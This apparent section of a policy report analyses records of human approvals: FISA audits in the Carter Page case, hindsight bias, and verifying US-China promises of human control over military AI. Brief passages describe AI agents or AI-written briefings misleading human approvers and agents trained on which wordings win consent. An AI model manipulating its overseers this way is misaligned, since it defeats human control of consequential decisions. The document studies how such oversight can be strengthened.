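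The record would also attract thieves, because it gathers material that an organisation may normally keep apart. The central record can instead hold only hashes, while each report stays with its owner. But someone can work out a short message from its hash. If a report says only "campers: yes" or "campers: no", anyone with the hash can hash both versions and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each report before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until someone needs to check the report.

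An outsider who can't read any of the reports can still learn from the length of the list that something is happening, for example if a military headquarters that usually files 40 reports a day suddenly files 400. The headquarters could add dummy entries to hide this, but they would make it harder for a reviewer to find the reports that mattered. Leaving the reports with their owners also lets an owner destroy one, whether to protect someone's privacy or to hide a mistake. The remaining hash shows that a report is missing but not what was in it, so an outside body may need to hold an encrypted copy.

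A record of everything an approver opened is also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use it to rank people by speed, which would discourage careful reading. Some approvers would open every report just to be seen doing so, and others might avoid opening a worrying one because the record would later prove they knew about it. Using the same key everywhere adds to the surveillance, since anyone who sees two approvals can tell they came from the same person. W3C warns of a similar problem with payments, where merchants could use a shared credential to link a customer's different cards.

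An organisation can limit this by recording only the period between a request and the decision, and by sealing the record until there is an accident, a complaint or a random audit. It should also keep the record away from whoever requests approval, because the displays and the decisions that followed them show which wordings get consent. A developer could train an agent on them, much as companies train models on users' ratings. Approvers, however, have good reason to want a copy, since it may be their best evidence of what others told them if someone later blames them for a decision.

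## Would such a record reveal a flawed approval?

The FBI has kept a partial version of such a record since 2001, and auditors have examined how well it works. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the bureau generally needs approval from a judge on a special court to wiretap or search someone it suspects of spying or terrorism. The judge must find probable cause (roughly, reasonable grounds) to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government appears before the judge, and the target generally gets no chance to challenge the order later.

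In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods procedures, named after the lawyer who drafted them. The agent on the case must assemble a file with a document supporting each factual claim in the application. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form stating that they checked each claim against the file. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the agent must recheck the old claims before each renewal.

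The application is already a written record of most of what the judge learns, and the Woods file gives the source of each claim, but neither lists what the FBI knew and left out.

### The surveillance of Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with Russia. Three renewals extended the surveillance to about 11 months, and a different judge approved each application. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed all four applications. His testimony to the Senate, *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019), lists seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. He found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the order.

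Of the 17 entries on the inspector general's list, 13 describe something the FBI omitted. For example, the FBI left out that Page had told one of its informants he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager he was allegedly conspiring with. It also left out that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told that agency about meetings with a Russian intelligence officer that the FBI cited against him.

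The most serious omission concerned Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whose reports were the only basis for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted parts of those reports. The last two renewals did not mention the contradictions. They said the FBI had met the source to corroborate Steele's reports and found the source "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally have concluded that the source had confirmed the reports. The Justice Department drew the same conclusion in a letter to the court in July 2018.

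The Woods procedures were not designed to catch this. They test whether a document supports what the application asserts, and the FBI really had judged the source truthful. For an informant's claim, the agent only has to show that the application repeats it accurately, not that it is true.

One error involved a falsified document. In June 2017 the supervisor who was to swear to the last renewal wanted to know definitively whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer asked the agency, which replied with an email indicating that Page had had a relationship with it. The lawyer forwarded the real email to a Justice Department attorney, but inserted the words "not a source" into the copy he sent the supervisor. The supervisor relied on the altered copy and signed. The lawyer pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement, though he said he had believed the words were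 accurate. A judge sentenced him to probation.

More senior officials than usual read the first application, but this did not help, because none of the Justice Department officials who approved it had the missing facts. Like Bybit's signers, they all depended on the same source. The inspector general's team examined more than a million documents and held over 170 interviews to find the omissions, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019). The team still could not establish exactly what the FBI's leaders had known, partly because nobody had kept minutes of their briefings.

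### What the wider audits found

The inspector general then checked whether other applications had similar problems. His auditors visited eight FBI offices and chose 29 applications that targeted Americans. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them, and for three of those did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 files all had problems, with an average of about 20 per application.

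The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed the 29 applications again and reported 209 errors to the court. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) breaks them down as follows.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim differs from the source document | 93 | The application said the target had returned from the country of concern, but the document named one on another continent |
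| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typing error | 38 | A slightly misquoted phrase |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | The application said an informant had heard something from the target's relative, but the document did not say so |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited social media for an informant's report |
| Errors the department considered material | 4 | The application said the target had praised an organisation, but not that the remark was meant to provoke the police |

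The department concluded that none of the 209 errors affected probable cause. Another 209 claims had no adequate support in the Woods file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. Comparing claims with a file therefore does catch many mistakes, but the auditors were not looking for omitted facts and found only a few. For that reason, *DOJ's Accounting of Its FISA Errors Cannot Be Compared* (2020), from the national security blog emptywheel, objects to comparing these counts with the 17 errors in Page's case, which were mostly omissions.

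Someone who had only the Woods files would have had little reason to single out the Page applications. The inspector general found 8 unsupported claims in the first and 16 in the last, according to emptywheel's *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020). emptywheel's *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020) adds that this was fewer on average than in the 29 audited applications. But the audit's final totals are lower than its early ones and come to about 14 problems per application, so it is safer to conclude that the Page applications were about average. It is unknown how many of the 29 had omissions as serious as those in Page's.

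The audits also found weaknesses in how the FBI kept the files. Of more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to early 2020, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file. The FBI told the court that it had accounted for all its files, but did not say how many it had rebuilt. A rebuilt file can show that support for a claim exists, but not that the agent had it when signing. Some agents also took documents out of an old file to make a new one for a renewal. Copies in a tamper-evident log would have revealed both the rebuilding and the removals.

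Supervisors were supposed to check every claim, but generally the only evidence that they had done so was their signature on the form. The inspector general could not tell how carefully any of them had checked the claims.

Earlier reviews had found similar problems. FBI and Justice Department lawyers regularly checked a sample of applications after the court had approved them. Their reports for the eight offices covered 42 applications and listed about 390 problems, none of which the lawyers considered material. The offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would check, so they had time to collect missing documents. FBI headquarters had not analysed the results as a whole.

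The reforms addressed omissions more directly. In 2019 the inspector general recommended that the form that agents use to request an application ask for any information that tends to disprove the case. In May 2020 the Justice Department began checking a sample of applications for completeness, which its officials described as slow but already useful. It also planned to stop announcing in advance which applications it would review. Since July 2021 the agent on the case has usually sworn to the application, instead of a manager at headquarters. Yet the agent still decides what to mention on the form, and many of the agents in Page's case said they had not recognised the missing facts as relevant or had not thought them significant.

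### When is a warrant invalid?

Police applying for an ordinary search warrant also usually see the judge without the suspect present. But if the search leads to a prosecution, the defendant can challenge the warrant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware*, decided in 1978, detectives had sworn that they had spoken to two people at the suspect's workplace, and his lawyer offered to show that they had not. The state courts refused to hear the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that they should have considered it and set out a test:

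1. The defendant must make what the U.S. Supreme Court calls a substantial preliminary showing that the police included a false statement, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.
2. The judge sets the disputed statement aside. If the rest of the application still supports probable cause, the challenge ends.
3. Otherwise the judge holds a hearing. If the defendant proves that the police lied or were reckless, and the rest does not support probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution cannot use what the search found.

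Lower courts generally treat deliberate or reckless omissions in a similar way, by adding the missing facts and asking whether probable cause would remain.

The first step is hard for a defendant who has not seen how the police prepared their application. An input record with a list of withheld material would help. But even a perfect record would not help if the police made an honest mistake, because the *Franks* rule exists to discourage police misconduct and covers only lies and recklessness.

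The Page case shows how difficult the second step can be. In August 2016, before the FBI team received Steele's reports, its lawyers considered probable cause a "close call" and did not apply for a surveillance order. Without those reports, the case would be roughly where it was in August, except that in October Page had told an informant that certain Russians had offered him an "open checkbook" for a think tank. The inspector general declined to speculate about what an informed judge would have done. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders lacked probable cause.

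Under *Franks*, a court also asks whether the remaining facts would justify a warrant, not whether the original judge would still have granted one. It can do this because the law sets a standard for warrants. An engineer deciding when to open a floodgate has no such standard, so a reviewer has to find out in some other way whether better information would have changed the decision.

### What a record shows about each failure

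A record can contain clear evidence of one kind of failure and no sign of another. The table is for records that nobody has altered since the approval.

| Failure | What the record shows | What a reviewer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misreport | The original data and the wrong account of it | Only to compare them |
| False input | The false data, stored as if true | Evidence from a source the deceiver did not control |
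| Display mismatch | The signed action and, if something captured it, the display | A capture made outside the compromised computer |
| Selection | What the approver received | A list of what the sender withheld |
| Framing | The exact wording | A judgement about whether the wording misled |

Misreports are the easiest to find, as the audit's 93 differences between claims and documents suggest. Software could have checked most of the dates in seconds. A person would still have to catch subtler errors, such as the claim in one application that a target supported a group when, according to the file, the target supported a cause. The altered email was also a misreport, because the correct version still existed. A record containing only the supervisor's copy would have preserved the change without revealing it. If the other agency had signed its email digitally, the inserted words would have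 invalidated the signature.

A false input may look more convincing because a record contains it. The Woods file could prove that Steele had made an allegation but not that it was true, just as a log of the false pressure readings at Natanz could prove only that they had been reported. A record can still show where an approval is vulnerable. A reviewer who traced each claim to its source would have seen that one of the five main parts of the first Page application depended entirely on Steele. If the truth comes out later, the record can also prove that the approver received the false information.

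For a display mismatch, it matters who makes the record. After the Bybit signers approved the theft, the wallet company's server still held a copy of the routine transfer, so a record taken from that server would have supported the thieves' version of events. A camera pointed at the screen would have captured the transfer the signers saw, which would not have matched the instruction the network carried out. Screenshots from the signers' computers might also have worked, since the thieves had altered only a web page, but more thorough malware could forge screenshots.

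When information was selected, a list of the withheld items lets a reviewer look for an omission, but someone has to read the items. At the imaginary dam, the engineer received four of the river authority's 40 reports. A reviewer who reads nine of the other 36 at random has a one in four chance of finding the ranger's report about the campers. A reviewer could feasibly read all 36, but not a million documents for every surveillance order, so the Justice Department checks only a sample for completeness.

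When the problem is framing, the record preserves the evidence, but people may still disagree about what it means. For example, when the FBI described the audit in July 2020, it said its review had found only two material errors and about 201 others, which "include minor typographical errors, such as misspelled words, and slight date inaccuracies". That was true, but the inspector general pointed out that 124 of the 201 were of other kinds. The statement is public, so anyone can check its wording, but no record can settle whether it was a fair summary of 29 long applications or an attempt to play the problem down.

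### Asking other people to decide again

A reviewer who finds an omission still has to show that it mattered. One way is to have two new groups make the same decision, one with exactly what the approver received and the other with the full file. If the groups approve at clearly different rates, the withheld material probably affects the decision.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) provide a model in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, because they changed the story around the fingerprints but not the prints. The five examiners did not know they were being tested, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, and the British Psychological Society notes that the examiners could use their usual laboratory equipment.

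Some of the four examiners who no longer declared a match might have changed their minds without the misleading story. The study had no comparison group to show how many, but later research allows a rough estimate. In 2012 Bradford Ulery and colleagues found that examiners who saw the same prints again after several months repeated about 89% of their matches. If each of the five examiners had an 11% chance of changing, at least four would do so only about once in 1,500 trials. The real chance may be higher, because examiners change their minds much more often about difficult prints.

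The direction of the effect can also vary. *Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* (2009) found that irrelevant context made fingerprint experts more reluctant to declare a match. The context influenced beginners more than experts, so the people who repeat a decision should have about as much experience as the original approver.

The original approver usually can't repeat the decision, because he or she already knows what happened. Suppose instead that 40 engineers from other dams repeat the floodgate decision, with 20 chosen at random to receive the original four reports and the other 20 to receive all 40 reports.

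| What the engineers received | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four reports | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| All 40 reports | 7 | 13 | 35% |

The difference is 45 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates and *n* is the number of people in each group, its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ] = √[ (0.80 × 0.20)/20 + (0.35 × 0.65)/20 ] ≈ 0.14

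The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 18 to 72 points. So the missing reports probably mattered, but how much is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would require about 150 engineers in each group, more than most investigators could find.

The result also does not prove what the original engineer would have done. Suppose that, at exactly these rates, 80 of 100 engineers would approve after seeing the four reports and 35 after seeing the full file. If all 35 were among the 80, the other 45 would have changed their answer, or 56% of those who first approved. But as many as 20 of the 35 could be people who refused at first and found the full file reassuring. Only 15 of the original 80 would then still approve, so 81% would have changed their answer. The chance that the original engineer would have refused after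 seeing the full file is therefore between 56% and 81%, before allowing for the small sample. The lower end is more likely if the withheld reports contained mostly bad news.

The same method can test for other failures. The second group receives the correct readings if the test is for a false input, or the same facts in different words if it is for framing. In the framing test, a difference between the groups' answers shows that the wording affected the answer, but not which answer was right.

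### The problem of hindsight

People who know that a decision ended badly tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Among those told that a flood had happened, most judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Instructing people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

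Investigators should therefore hide the outcome instead of asking people to ignore it. This can be difficult, because engineers asked to reconsider a floodgate opening will guess that something went wrong. Both groups may then refuse almost everything, which would hide the effect of the missing reports. Mixing the case with ordinary ones, most of which ended well, makes this less likely. Comparing the two groups also removes some of the bias, since suspicion should affect both about equally.

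Hindsight can also influence which material investigators choose. Someone who knows that campers drowned will put the ranger's report on top of the file, although at the time it was one of 40. A fair test gives engineers all 40 reports in their original order. If most of them still approve because they overlook the ranger's report, leaving it out may not have changed the original decision. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who had a complete log of an AI agent's actions still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests.

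The test also cannot easily recreate the pressure of the original decision. Officers reviewing the data from USS Vincennes in a quiet room would not have faced the noise, the gunfight or the countdown to impact. Investigators could learn little from these officers' approval rates about how the captain should have acted, but the difference between the groups might still show how much the false report of the aircraft's descent mattered.

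### Detection after the action

Most of these checks happen too late to stop the action. By the time the auditors examined the 29 surveillance applications, the surveillance had ended in every case. The report on Carter Page appeared more than two years after the last order against him expired. The tapes from the Vincennes corrected the official account of Flight 655 within about a month and a half, but the ship had already shot down the plane and killed everyone on it.

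Later detection can still prevent harm when approvals repeat. The seven errors in the first Page application went unnoticed and reappeared in all three renewals. A completeness check during the first 90 days could have prevented about eight of the 11 months of surveillance, or at least given the next judge accurate information. After a single, irreversible action, detection can only help to compensate victims, assign responsibility and improve the next decision.

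Some comparisons are quick enough to make before the action. A separate computer can check within milliseconds whether the signed instruction matches the one awaiting execution, and software can compare a summary's figures with the original readings. Finding a significant omission takes longer, because somebody has to read what the sender left out. An organisation can delay a planned floodgate opening until somebody has done this, but Captain Rogers had only minutes to decide.

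Supporters of records could reply that they also prevent manipulation by deterring it. A person who expects an audit has a reason to be honest even if the audit comes later. Suppose an official gains *G* by misleading an approver and loses *L* if somebody finds out. If *q* is the chance of an audit and *r* is the chance that the audit reveals the deception, a purely self-interested official is deterred when

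*q* × *r* × *L* > *G*

The audit's figures suggest that, before the reforms, lawyers checked very roughly one surveillance application in ten. If a check caught one deliberate omission in five, the chance of discovery would be 2%, and the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter an omission. Checking every application, or finding omissions more reliably, would deter more people without harsher penalties.

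Evidence from the Page case is discouraging. Horowitz reported that the investigators had expected close scrutiny of their applications, yet three hand-picked teams made basic errors. The lawyer altered the email even though the Justice Department attorney and the other agency had the original. But this is a single case, and when a record deters someone, there is no scandal to study. Horowitz also found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who prepared the applications. Deterrence does not stop someone from omitting a fact they did not realize was important, though the prospect of an audit might make them look harder.

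Records may also change how people manipulate an approver without preventing the manipulation. Someone who knows that the system stores every written summary can make a misleading argument by telephone. Someone who knows that auditors compare claims with documents can avoid false claims and leave out inconvenient facts. A record that captures everything except omissions could therefore make selective reporting more common.

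Deterrence is weakest against people the victim's authorities cannot punish. Publicly blaming North Korea's Lazarus Group for the Bybit theft did not bring the money back. The thieves quickly covered their tracks, probably to delay detection, but they seem not to have needed to prevent it. When an action is irreversible, a manipulator keeps the benefit even if investigators later reconstruct every step.

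Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 is manipulated, each successful manipulation costs £1 million, and a check costs £2,000 and detects 60% of manipulations. Checking before the action prevents an average loss of £6,000 per request. Checking afterwards recovers £5,400 if staff can get back 90% of the losses they detect. If they can recover nothing, the later check saves money only by deterring people, and it would have to deter one manipulation in five to cover its cost. An organisation with limited staff should therefore check irreversible actions beforehand and audit a sample of the others later.

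## Could rival states or firms rely on each other's input records?

The inspector general who audited the FBI's surveillance applications could demand the bureau's files and question its agents, but a rival government or company usually can't do this when it checks another's records. Suppose a state promises that a person will make decisions such as whether to fire a missile, and later shows its rival a thousand approvals with valid signatures. The rival can check the signatures, but the state controls both the record and what its officers saw before they signed. It could have given them a summary that left only one sensible answer. It could also have had an officer with no real power sign the orders while someone else, or a computer, made the decisions.

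Two companies that promised each other that people would approve their AI agents' riskiest actions would face the same problem, but they have remedies that states lack. They can let an auditor read everything in confidence, and if one sues the other, a court can order both to produce documents, which nobody can order the United States and China to do.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

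In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported.

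The sentence does not define control or specify what the person must know or how either side could check. A president who ordered a launch because of a false display like NORAD's in 1979 would have kept the promise. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a more recent example of the danger, a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026.

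The two governments have since widened the promise without adding a way to check it. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China said in its account of the visit that AI "must be kept under human control". The United States, in its account, announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to War on the Rocks, neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification.

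After Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations are major or how much a person must do.

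Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, both could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has officially endorsed his proposals. The two countries would have to agree on a definition before any inspection, because inspectors need a written rule to check against.

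### What the host and the inspector fear

Arms control negotiators have long experience of checking claims made by a party that controls the evidence. The state that owns the weapons, called the host, fears that a close look at a warhead will reveal its design, while the inspector fears that the host will dismantle a fake and keep the real warhead. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worry about leaks has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

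Input records create the same conflict. The sensor readings and intelligence reports behind a military decision would show a rival what the host can detect and what it misses. If the host redacts them, the rival cannot tell whether someone chose the inputs to produce a particular answer.

One partial solution is an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows only "pass" or "fail". Britain and Norway described their joint work on one in a paper to the NPT Review Conference (2010), a meeting of countries in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The UK government (2010) reported that the two countries tried two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector.

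Both sides then have to trust the device instead of each other. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, distinguish two checks. The host certifies that the device will not leak secrets, and the inspector authenticates it, confirming that nobody has tampered with it. These checks conflict because a host that takes the device apart to look for hidden transmitters could also alter it.

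New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Under it, inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead. The host country could partly dismantle the equipment while the inspectors watched, and kept it in its own building between inspections. This was tolerable partly because the equipment only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

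Vavrek and colleagues assume that a determined host can defeat seals, locks and passwords. In one attack they tried, malicious software duplicated 10% of the radiation detections during the hours of an inspection, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its material would look complete. A hash of the measurement program would not have exposed this, because the attack changed a different file that the program used. They propose running the device through a secret series of random settings before handing it over, repeating the series when it comes back, and comparing the results. In their demonstration the comparison detected two kinds of tampering, but they still describe authentication as an open problem.

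Another approach is to make the device simple enough to inspect completely. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a barrier from about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre across, with no software. It works as follows:

1. A machine fires pulses of neutrons at the object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner.
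2. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within time windows that both sides chose in advance. It discards every other signal before anyone can record it.
3. A metal foil of secret thickness stands in the beam. The count therefore depends on both the foil and the object, which prevents the inspector from working out the object's design.
4. The inspector compares the count with one from a reference object measured behind the same foil.

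The barrier distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Only 15 of its components carry the raw signal. But someone could substitute a component at the factory or during shipping. The study also did not cover the detector, its power supply or the cables.

The comparison also needs a reference warhead that is certainly real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. That warhead is likely to be real because a state that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with fake ones.

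A rival has no standard record of an honest approval to compare against, since two well-informed officers may receive quite different briefings on different days. The closest substitute may be to inspect the data that the host uses for its own defence, because falsifying that data would endanger the host. Even so, the host could give accurate data to the people who really decide and an edited version to the officer who signs.

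### Cameras in someone else's building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, leaves equipment in plants that other people run. A device may have to work unattended for three months, and inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data when they return (Richter, 2008, *Containment and Surveillance*). At one count, the IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide.

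The agency's cameras protect the optical sensor and critical electronics inside a housing that reveals tampering, and three layers of cryptography protect the images. The agency first used this system in 2010, and *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* projected that it would need replacing from 2025 as the technology became obsolete. Such obsolescence is a practical problem for any record meant to last for decades.

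If the housing and the keys are secure, a signed image proves that a particular camera captured that scene at that time. This would prevent a host from passing off old footage as current, much as the Stuxnet attackers replayed old pressure readings at Natanz. But a host might still stage an event in front of the lens, or do the forbidden work in another building.

The agency has faced the second problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses why the standard inspection agreements were not designed to detect secret facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. A state that promised to record its approvals could likewise send its most sensitive orders through another system that keeps no record.

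### Publishing hashes now and opening records later

A state could send its rival a hash of each month's input records and reveal some of the records years later, when they are less secret. Once it had sent the hash, the state could not change or drop a record unnoticed, as with the river authority's signed list of reports.

The value of opening records to a rival depends on who chooses them. If the state chooses, it will open the flattering ones, and the rival will learn little, as the Senate did from six reports out of 59. If the rival chooses, the state may refuse, citing secrecy. Buyers in Milgrom's model could assume the worst about whatever a salesman withheld, but states have real secrets, so a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating. The two sides could agree in advance on how many refusals each may make, and count any further refusal as a violation.

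A record staged from the start will still match its hash ten years later. The long delay can help expose it, though, because defectors, leaks and captured archives may in the meantime reveal facts that the record should contain. A state that commits to a false account today has to guess what its rival will know by then.

### Drawing approvals at random

Random inspection prevents either side from choosing which approvals are opened. Suppose the host has committed to 8,000 numbered approvals. Each side secretly picks a number from 1 to 8,000, combines it with a long random value, and sends the other side a hash of the two. Both sides then reveal what they hashed and add their picks together, subtracting 8,000 if the total is higher than that. They open the approval with the resulting number. Neither side can control the result, because each committed to its pick before seeing the other's.

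Suppose that 2% of the approvals rest on curated inputs, meaning inputs that someone selected or altered to get a yes. If *p* is that share, *r* is the chance that inspectors recognise the fault when they see it, and *n* is the number of approvals they open, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

If 2% of approvals are faulty and inspectors open 100 at random, recognising every fault they see, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. If they recognise only 30% of the faults, the chance falls to 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 0.45, and they would have to open about 336 approvals to raise it to 0.87 again.

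The formula assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of noticing each fault. But a state would probably use the same technique every time, and inspectors would either know how to spot it or not. If there is a 30% chance that they know how, opening more approvals soon stops helping, as the last column shows.

| Approvals opened | Inspectors recognise every fault | They recognise each fault 30% of the time | 30% chance that they can recognise the technique at all |
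|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 300 | Over 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 500 | Over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Recognizing manipulated or selected inputs more reliably therefore helps more than checking a larger sample, but it requires access to the material the host most wants to protect. Detecting selection requires access to what the officer was not shown, which may include the host's best intelligence.

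Inspectors can also mistakenly flag honest approvals. If they do this 1% of the time, a sample of 100 will produce on average about one false accusation and, at a 30% recognition rate, only 0.6 correct ones. The host could then plausibly deny any single finding, so the two sides would need a way to settle disputes before either treated a finding as proof of cheating.

### When only one decision matters

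Sampling measures how often something happens, so it suits a promise about thousands of routine approvals. It gives little protection against a state that behaves honestly 9,999 times and curates the inputs to one catastrophic order. If inspectors open 100 of the 10,000 approvals, they have a 1% chance of picking that order, and even then they would find it only after the missiles had been launched. The 9,999 honest approvals would also make the curated one more believable.

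Inspectors could instead examine every approval in the gravest category and sample only the rest. Nobody has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, however, so there are no recent approvals of nuclear use to examine. Inspectors could study exercises and false alarms, which would at least show whether officers normally see raw sensor data or only a summary. But a host can follow the procedure in exercises and still bypass it in a war. Threatening to punish cheating afterwards probably wouldn't prevent this, because a leader who is prepared to start a nuclear war has already accepted worse consequences.

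### Sensors that neither side controls alone

The two sides could make the inputs more trustworthy by building a sensor with two signing chips, one from each country, and accepting a reading only if both chips had signed it. Neither side could then forge a reading alone. Inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the host pick one at random for use. The inspectors and the host could then take the others apart together to look for hidden parts.

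Such sensors work best on events that both sides can observe. A shared feed from satellites that detect missile launches would let a rival check whether an officer's display had been accurate. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a centre in Moscow for exchanging launch warnings, but it never operated.

The two sides could jointly build a camera to monitor the approver's screen, with an information barrier that reports only whether the figures shown match the sensor's. This would catch false readings added after the sensor, misreported figures and some display mismatches. It would not catch the selective omission of facts, because the two sides would have to agree beforehand which omissions count as a failure, and no short list would cover every crisis.

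Even a single "pass" can reveal to the enemy that a decision is under way if it arrives while a president is considering a launch. To avoid this, the device would have to hold its results for days or weeks, so it could not stop a bad order.

Physical evidence is even scarcer when an AI system prepares the briefing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on measurements that independent experts can repeat and validate, while AI systems have no comparable test for harmful outcomes before they occur. Even if inspectors confirmed which model wrote a summary, they might still be unable to tell whether its developer had trained it to favour attack.

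### Does a partial record build confidence or false assurance?

Supporters of partial records can point to Cold War arrangements that worked without proof. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are voluntary and easy to abandon. Russia, for example, announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. But abandoning a measure can itself be a useful warning. If a state suddenly stopped sending its monthly hashes, its rival would have a reason to ask why.

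The case for relying on input records is stronger when the host does not want to cheat. If an AI system or an outside hacker is misleading its officers, the host has good reason to find out. So does its rival, since neither side gains from an accidental war. They could tell each other how false information had reached an approver without sharing the secret files involved. The planned incident channel might serve this purpose, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that its durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

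Critics can reply that people will treat a partial record as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose an official thinks a rival is equally likely to be honest or to be curating the information behind 2% of its approvals. Inspectors check the records for 100 approvals and find nothing wrong. If they recognise every fault, the chance that the rival is cheating falls from 50% to about 12%. If they recognise each fault only 30% of the time, it falls to about 35%. An official who assumes perfect recognition when the true rate is 30% will underestimate the risk by a factor of about three, and may relax precautions that were sensible before the inspection.

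Both arguments seem right, but about different promises. For routine decisions, where there are many approvals and a mistake is survivable, even weak sampling makes systematic cheating harder to sustain. The promise about nuclear weapons concerns a decision that may be made only once, using inputs that the host will not show anyone. Records could help two worried governments learn from each other's false alarms, but inspections would not remove a rival's need for defences against a manipulated launch order.
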